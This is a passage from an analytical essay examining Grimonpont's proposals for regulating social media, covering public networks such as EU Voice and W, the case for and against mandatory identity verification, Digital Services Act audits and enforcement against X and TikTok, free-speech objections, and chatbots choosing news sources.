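The 2020 experiment supports him. Users with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram, and some of the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Interoperability would let a public network reach people's existing contacts, but it would not make that network as compelling as TikTok. Closing that gap would require limits on what commercial platforms may do to hold people's attention.

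The EU has already run a small public network. In April 2022 its data protection supervisor opened EU Voice, a Mastodon server where EU institutions could post. It closed in May 2024 after no other institution agreed to take it over. Ordinary citizens could not open accounts, so the closure is weak evidence about public demand, but it does show that a public network needs an owner with a lasting budget.

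A much larger project, a "European Public Social Network", is at an early stage. The European Commission registered a citizens' initiative for it on 4 March 2026, as announced in *New initiative registered* (2026). The organisers want EU legislation to create a network that would "be funded by the society and be under its oversight", according to the Commission's press release *Commission registers European Citizens' Initiative calling for a European social media platform*. Registration only confirms that the request meets the formal conditions.

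The organisers had six months to begin collecting signatures. They then need a million signatures within a year, from at least seven member states, according to Digital Watch's *EU citizens propose public social media network under new initiative*. If they succeed, the Commission would have to examine the proposal but would not have to build the network.

Private investors have moved faster, and W, a Swedish-based competitor to X, launched its public beta on 17 June 2026. The network advertises European hosting, verified human users and the AT Protocol, the open standard that Bluesky developed. António Costa, the president of the European Council, posted his support there, according to CE Report's *European social network W launches to challenge X*. IT Brief UK notes that well-known accounts don't guarantee that a new network will keep an active audience. W is a company, so it lacks the public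 ownership Grimonpont wants, but it tests his other idea, compulsory identity checks.

### Does every account need a passport?

Grimonpont told Ara that almost nobody minds showing their face in a public square, and that the internet should work the same way. He said Facebook deletes six billion fake accounts a year, which suggests it has more fake accounts than real ones. He thinks only strict identity verification can fix this. His next sentence is garbled in Ara's English version, and he did not explain whether other users would see a person's real name.

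The six billion figure is close to what Meta reported for 2022, but it doesn't support his conclusion. It counts accounts removed over a year, most of which Meta says it catches within minutes of registration. Far fewer are active at any time. Meta put them at under 5% of Facebook's daily users in late 2025, according to villamercedes.info's *Perfiles falsos, bots y verificación en redes sociales* (2026). Meta has an interest in a low estimate, and even 5% of roughly two billion daily users would be 100 million accounts. The same page reports that Meta removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to criminal scam centres in 2025, which is a better argument for verification than the six billion figure.

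Verification would do less against disinformation, because confirming people's identities doesn't change what they believe. Later in the interview, Grimonpont said that most disinformation comes from people who sincerely believe what they post, and that the bigger problem is the algorithm that amplifies them.

His comparison with the square also supports his case less than it seems to. People in a square show their faces, but they don't wear name badges, and nobody keeps a permanent record of their conversations. Most are strangers to one another, so being there is closer to using a pseudonym than a real name.

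Some people badly need that protection. In November 2010 Facebook took down "We Are All Khaled Said", an Egyptian page against police brutality that later helped start the 2011 uprising, because its administrator was using a false name. The page returned after an Egyptian activist living in the United States agreed to run it under her own name. Katharina Kleinen-von Königslöw, a communications scholar in Hamburg, argues that anonymity matters especially for minorities, who could otherwise become targets of hate campaigns. She also accepts that compulsory identification could slow bot farms, as Statement's *With WSocial, Europe's Elites Build Their Own X* reports.

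Journalists' sources run a similar risk. An official who contacts a reporter through a verified account leaves a record that a court or a hacker might obtain.

From 2007 a South Korean law required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from the company behind the Nate and Cyworld sites. The constitutional court unanimously struck the law down the following year, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. Leaks are still a danger. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

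A French government reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, further weakens the case for universal identity checks. The government says that online anonymity does not really exist, because the authorities can already trace offenders from connection data. That claim is too strong for foreign operators who hide their connections, but such checks may add little against ordinary offenders in France.

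Verification does not have to put anyone's name in the platform's files. Cryptographers know how to build a system that works roughly like this:

1. A public office checks a person's passport once. The person's phone creates a secret number, *s*, and the office signs it digitally without seeing it.
2. When the person joins a network, the phone calculates a code, *c* = H(*s*, network name). H is a one-way function, which means that nobody can feasibly work back from *c* to *s*.
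3. The phone sends *c* with a mathematical proof that it comes from a properly signed secret. The proof reveals neither *s* nor the person's name.
4. The network checks whether it already has an account with that code. If it doesn't, the person can open one under any pseudonym.

A person always produces the same code on a given network, so the network can refuse them a second account or keep them out if it has banned them. Each network receives a different code for that person, so companies can't match their users by code. The office has to refuse to issue anyone a second certificate while still helping people who lose their phones.

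Designers would also have to decide whether a court could learn the name behind a code. If nobody keeps a record linking the two, dissidents are safer but some offenders escape. A trusted body could keep the record, but a later government could misuse it.

The EU already has part of the technology. In April 2026 it unveiled a free app that confirms a user's age, according to Bloomberg's *EU Unveils Age Verification App as Social Media Bans Gain Steam* (2026). Such credentials can prove age without disclosing other personal data, as Esade's *The best way to verify age on social media* discusses. They would help to enforce the minimum age of fifteen that Grimonpont favours, but they wouldn't stop fake accounts by themselves, because one adult could use a valid proof of age to open hundreds.

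Even a code that limits each person to one account has gaps. People can sell or rent their accounts, a hostile state can issue real passports to invented citizens, and a verified user can let an AI system write every post. Refugees and others without papers could also be shut out.

W is an example of how such a compromise may work. Users scan a passport or identity card, and the company allows anonymous participation but gives priority to accounts under verified real names (Tarre, 2026, *W sets June beta launch with Europe figures tracker*). Someone with good reason to stay anonymous could therefore post but would reach fewer people.

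A citizens' initiative described in Identity Week's *Commission concludes eligibility checks for two European citizens initiatives on digital identity* asks for digital identity checks to stay voluntary, privacy-preserving and non-discriminatory. Algorithmic pluralism would make a voluntary system more useful, because users who worry about bots could choose a feed that shows only verified accounts. This voluntary system would be much weaker than the strict one Grimonpont wants. Fake accounts would still exist, but they would lose part of their audience, and dissidents could still publish without proving their identity.

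## Transparency, audits and the European rules

If a law requires platforms to promote reliable news or open their feeds to outside services, someone outside the companies has to check that they comply. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets up the most detailed system for these checks, but Grimonpont has said surprisingly little about it.

At the Assemblée nationale in July 2023, Grimonpont called the act well directed but too timid. He did not mention audits or the disclosure of ranking criteria, but he imagined platforms committing to democratic principles when they recommend certain types of content. He was judging the act's text before its results could be seen, since its main duties for the largest platforms only took effect that August.

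Two years later he told Ara that "we have regulated little or nothing", partly because politicians benefit from social media. This was wrong about Europe in June 2025, because the European Commission had already opened DSA investigations into X, TikTok and Meta. The claim is more accurate if he meant the advertising model, which the DSA restricts only in some respects, for example by banning advertisements that target minors using their personal data.

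Christophe Deloire of RSF made the best-known criticism of the act at the hearing, saying that asking platforms to assess their own risks was like asking Monsanto to assess the health risks of its weedkiller glyphosate. Grimonpont later told the deputies that he entirely agreed with Deloire that how the platforms are built is what matters. He did not repeat the comparison or propose a different kind of audit.

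### From published criteria to a fine

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and that the Commission has designated. The act sets out a sequence of duties, starting with disclosure (Council of the European Union, 2022).

Under Article 27, a platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in its recommendations and why. It doesn't have to publish the weight of each one. A platform that gave quality no weight in the formula used earlier to illustrate a quality rule could comply by stating that it ranks posts by predicted engagement. Deloire objected that this discloses the platforms' intentions but not the actual text of their law.

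Publishing an algorithm's weights can reveal what a general description, such as "Twitter considers likes and replies", leaves out. When Twitter published much of its ranking code in 2023, the accompanying notes gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5 and a predicted like a weight of 0.5. One expected reply therefore counted as much as 27 expected likes, although people often reply because a post annoys them. Twitter did not release the data and trained models that predict who will reply, so outsiders could not reproduce anyone's feed. Full transparency would also require letting outsiders test the system.

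Articles 34 and 35 deal with systemic risks, the society-wide harms that a service may cause or worsen. At least once a year, and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact, a platform must examine four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including free expression and media pluralism
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
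- harm to public health, minors and people's wellbeing, and gender-based violence

The platform has to consider how its recommendation algorithm affects each of these and then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The act's list of measures includes changing the algorithm, better moderation, age checks and more information for users.

This gives Grimonpont a legal basis he would otherwise lack, because companies must now take responsibility for the social effects of their ranking. But the act requires platforms to manage risks, not to rank content by public interest. A feed of nothing but harmless football clips and cooking videos, which users could easily stop watching, would probably comply. It would still crowd out climate science with trivia, which Grimonpont considers potentially even worse than disinformation. No article of the act sets a minimum weight for quality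 or requires citizens to have a say in ranking.

Article 37 then requires an independent audit each year. The platform hires and pays an outside organisation to check whether it has met its duties, and must give the auditors access to its data and premises. The auditors must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and they cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", they also recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it won't.

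The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, together with its risk assessment, but may remove confidential information. The Commission receives the full version. Citizens therefore learn more than they did before the act, though the company initially decides what to remove.

Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but the usefulness of that option depends on its design. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice, and Meta appealed. Users and associations can therefore enforce parts of the act in court without waiting for the European Commission.

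Article 40 opens the companies' data to researchers. An academic in Paris can apply to the French regulator, Arcom, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland, makes the final decision. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and publish their results free of charge. The platform then has 15 days to object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and the regulator has another 15 to decide.

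The detailed rules for this procedure only came into force on 29 October 2025. The procedure could eventually settle some of the factual disputes behind Grimonpont's case, such as how much of the spread of falsehoods comes from ranking and how much from people's own choices. It gives researchers data but no power to make a platform test a different algorithm. Non-profit groups outside research organisations have a weaker right, which covers only publicly visible data on the platform.

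If these steps fail, the Commission can investigate. It can order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them, as the law firm Freshfields points out. It can accept binding promises from the company or impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue, its maximum fine would have been almost $10 billion.

Much of a Commission investigation happens out of public view. When the Commission questioned TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat about their recommendation algorithms in October 2024, RSF asked the three companies to publish their answers. Grimonpont wants citizens to decide collectively how information circulates, and they would struggle to do that if only the Commission knew how the current system works.

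### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission's quickest success directly concerned the attention economy. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded people for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. TikTok had not done the risk assessment that the act requires before such a launch. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the scheme, and TikTok withdrew it within days. In August 2024 the company made a binding commitment not to bring it back in the EU.

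The Commission imposed the first fine, of €120 million, on X on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening its investigation. Of this, €45 million was for misleading users with blue ticks, which X sold as a sign of verification without properly checking who was behind an account. Another €35 million was for an inadequate archive of advertisements and €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in February 2026.

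The fine shows that the transparency duties can be enforced, but it did not penalise X for how it ranks posts. The Commission is examining ranking in a separate and harder case. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about X's recommendation algorithm, and a year later it widened the investigation to cover X's switch to recommendations based on Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI.

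The case against TikTok is the closest to Grimonpont's concerns. On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that the app's design was addictive and broke the act. It objected to endless scrolling, videos that start by themselves, push notifications and the highly personalised feed. It said that TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time warnings. It suggested phasing out endless scrolling, introducing effective breaks and changing the recommendation algorithm.

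TikTok rejected these findings, which are preliminary and do not establish a breach. The company has the right to reply before any decision. Whatever the outcome, the reasoning matters because the Commission treated the way a platform holds attention as a risk in itself, even when every video is legal. Grimonpont had complained in 2023 that the act did not address the competition for attention. If the courts uphold the Commission's interpretation, he was too pessimistic about what the act can do, although TikTok would still earn its money from advertising.

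Regulating algorithms can also protect teenagers who are above a minimum age. At a conference held by the French child protection association e-Enfance (2026), a speaker described a girl who discovered social media at fifteen and a half, fell into severe depression within six months after seeing shocking content, and took her own life. The speaker concluded that the real issue is the regulation of algorithms, because a ban for under-15s does nothing for older teenagers. One family's account cannot establish the cause of a death, but the limit of fifteen that Grimonpont supports would still not cover older teenagers.

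RSF has also pursued X under French criminal law. In November 2024 it filed a complaint over a fake video, made to look like a BBC report, that claimed RSF had produced a study of Nazi sympathies among Ukrainian soldiers. RSF had reported posts containing the video, but X left them up. RSF filed another complaint against X in France in 2026. Separately, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation in 2025 into whether X had manipulated its algorithm, and searched the company's French offices in February 2026.

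A criminal case can identify individuals who broke the law, which a fine on a company does not. But it is a clumsy way to regulate ranking, because prosecutors have to prove a specific offence. An algorithm that favours whatever keeps people watching may not involve one if its owner openly says that is what it does.

### Who should pay the auditor?

Deloire's comparison with Monsanto has a basis in EU pesticide law, which requires manufacturers to supply safety studies of their own products. Public authorities then examine the studies and decide whether to allow the product on the market. Under the DSA, a platform can change its ranking overnight without anyone's approval. Even for a feature with critical impact, it only has to complete its own assessment first. The lack of required outside approval before a change reaches millions of people is therefore a greater weakness than the fact that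 companies make the first assessment themselves.

Prior approval would also have drawbacks. Platforms adjust their ranking constantly, and an authority that had to approve every change would either delay improvements or approve most changes with little scrutiny. Prior approval would also give a public body a veto over how people receive news. A narrower rule could require approval only for major changes, such as a completely new recommendation model or a reward scheme like the one in TikTok Lite.

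The auditors' independence is a more obvious problem, since a company that dislikes its auditor can hire another one the next year. The act forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still hope to keep the client.

Evidence from pollution control suggests that it matters who chooses and pays auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the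 plants went on to pollute less.

The EU could copy much of this without a new tax. Under Article 43, the largest platforms already pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them. The Commission or an independent body could raise the fee, choose the auditors and pay them from the proceeds. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it is unclear which mattered most, but the EU could adopt them together.

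Even a better-paid and more independent auditor would need to know what to measure. An inspector in Gujarat could compare the particles in a chimney with a legal limit, but no such limit exists for "negative effects on civic discourse". Under the Commission's auditing rules, platforms give auditors the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance, so where the act is vague, auditors would naturally start from the company's definition.

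The first published audits appeared in late November 2024. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion, but breaking a single obligation is enough to get one. Some auditors declined to give an opinion on matters that the Commission was already investigating, which left gaps on some of the most important questions. The reports were useful for finding missing procedures and unclear terms and conditions, but they didn't establish whether a platform's algorithm makes public debate worse.

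Defenders of the act can answer that self-assessment and audits are only its early stages, and that the Commission can reject both. The cases against X and TikTok support this answer, but each took about two years to reach a fine or a preliminary finding, while a platform can introduce a new algorithm in an afternoon. In France, the deputies Thierry Sother and Jérémie Iordanoff put forward a resolution titled in part the "democratic urgency" of applying the act in full, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. On this view, the EU should use the powers it has before writing new ones. That seems right for addictive design, where the Commission has found grounds to act. But applying the act in full won't create a duty to promote quality, because the act doesn't contain one.

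### Does the act threaten free speech?

Other critics think the rules already go too far. Civilization Works (2025), an American advocacy group, argues that the EU and France could soon force platforms to censor American users. Its report deals mainly with France, including the criminal proceedings against X, but it also says that Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner in charge of digital policy, threatened Elon Musk with sanctions over an interview with Donald Trump. Breton did publish a warning letter in August 2024, though he sent it shortly before the interview. The Commission said he had not cleared the letter with its president. Breton resigned the following month, and X received no penalty for the interview.

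The episode shows how an official could misuse the act, though it is a poor example of censorship. "Civic discourse" is vague enough that a politician can present an opponent's broadcast as a risk to it, and a nervous company might remove lawful posts without waiting for an order. Article 36 adds to the concern because it lets the Commission require platforms to take special measures for up to three months in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health, and extend them by three more. The platform chooses the measures, and the Commission has to publish its decision.

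A French deputy raised this worry in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, asking whether the Commission had directly or indirectly pressed the interior ministry to have political content flagged or removed. The question is not evidence that this happened, but a government should be able to answer it. The issue is becoming more sensitive in France as Arcom moves from broadcasting into overseeing online platforms. Szczepanski (2026), in *“Disinformation,” “hate,” “systemic risks”*, calls this a major institutional shift, at a time when the political consensus behind it is beginning to waver.

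The strongest reply is that platforms must include damage to free expression among the risks they assess, and must consider fundamental rights when they choose a remedy. Also, neither the €120 million fine on X nor the case against TikTok has told a company which opinions to show. The fine concerned verification ticks, advertisements and data, and the TikTok case concerns endless scrolling.

Part of the objection still holds despite this reply, because the Commission is a political executive that also investigates and fines the largest platforms. Courts can review its decisions, but only after years of uncertainty. An independent authority would be better placed to enforce the rules, particularly if Grimonpont's stronger proposals became law. He himself warned the deputies about drifting into centralised censorship, and a body that could decide how much quality counts in everyone's feed would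 have far more influence over speech than one that checks advertising archives.

The complaint about cost is weaker for the biggest companies. The annual supervisory fee cannot exceed 0.05% of a provider's worldwide net income. Meta, whose net income was about $62 billion in 2024, would pay at most about $31 million, and a company with no profit pays nothing. Audits and compliance staff cost extra, but the threshold of 45 million users exempts small firms from these duties.

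That threshold is based on the number of users, not influence over public debate, so it also covers companies that have little to do with Grimonpont's concerns. The German fashion retailer Zalando, like X, has to assess its effect on elections. Zalando challenged its designation and lost at the General Court in September 2025. The law eases the burden by requiring assessments in proportion to the risks, but lighter rules for shops would save money without weakening those on social networks.

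### When a chatbot chooses the sources

Chatbots raise similar questions because they select which sources to use when answering queries about the news. Grimonpont told Ara that major media outlets were making deals with internet giants "without any guarantee of integrity or pluralism", much as they had once rushed to social networks for an audience. His employer, RSF, tried to obtain guarantees through the EU's AI Act by joining talks on a code of practice. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explains that the code details how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their obligations. RSF walked out on 2 April 2025, citing the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the industry's overwhelming influence, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. RSF's head of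 technology, Berthier (2025), wrote that it would not play the "useful idiots" of self-regulation. Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act shared part of the concern, complaining that the draft had made the assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy entirely voluntary, Eunews reported. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, and developers can choose whether to sign it, as WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes. By leaving, RSF avoided endorsing a weak text but also gave up the chance to improve the last draft. The problem remains, and in September 2026 RSF reported that AI chatbots were passing on content from Russian state media under EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Les chatbots d'IA diffusent des contenus de médias d'État russes sanctionnés* (2026). The DSA may prove more useful here than the code, because a chatbot that searches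 the web can count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for the strictest duties.
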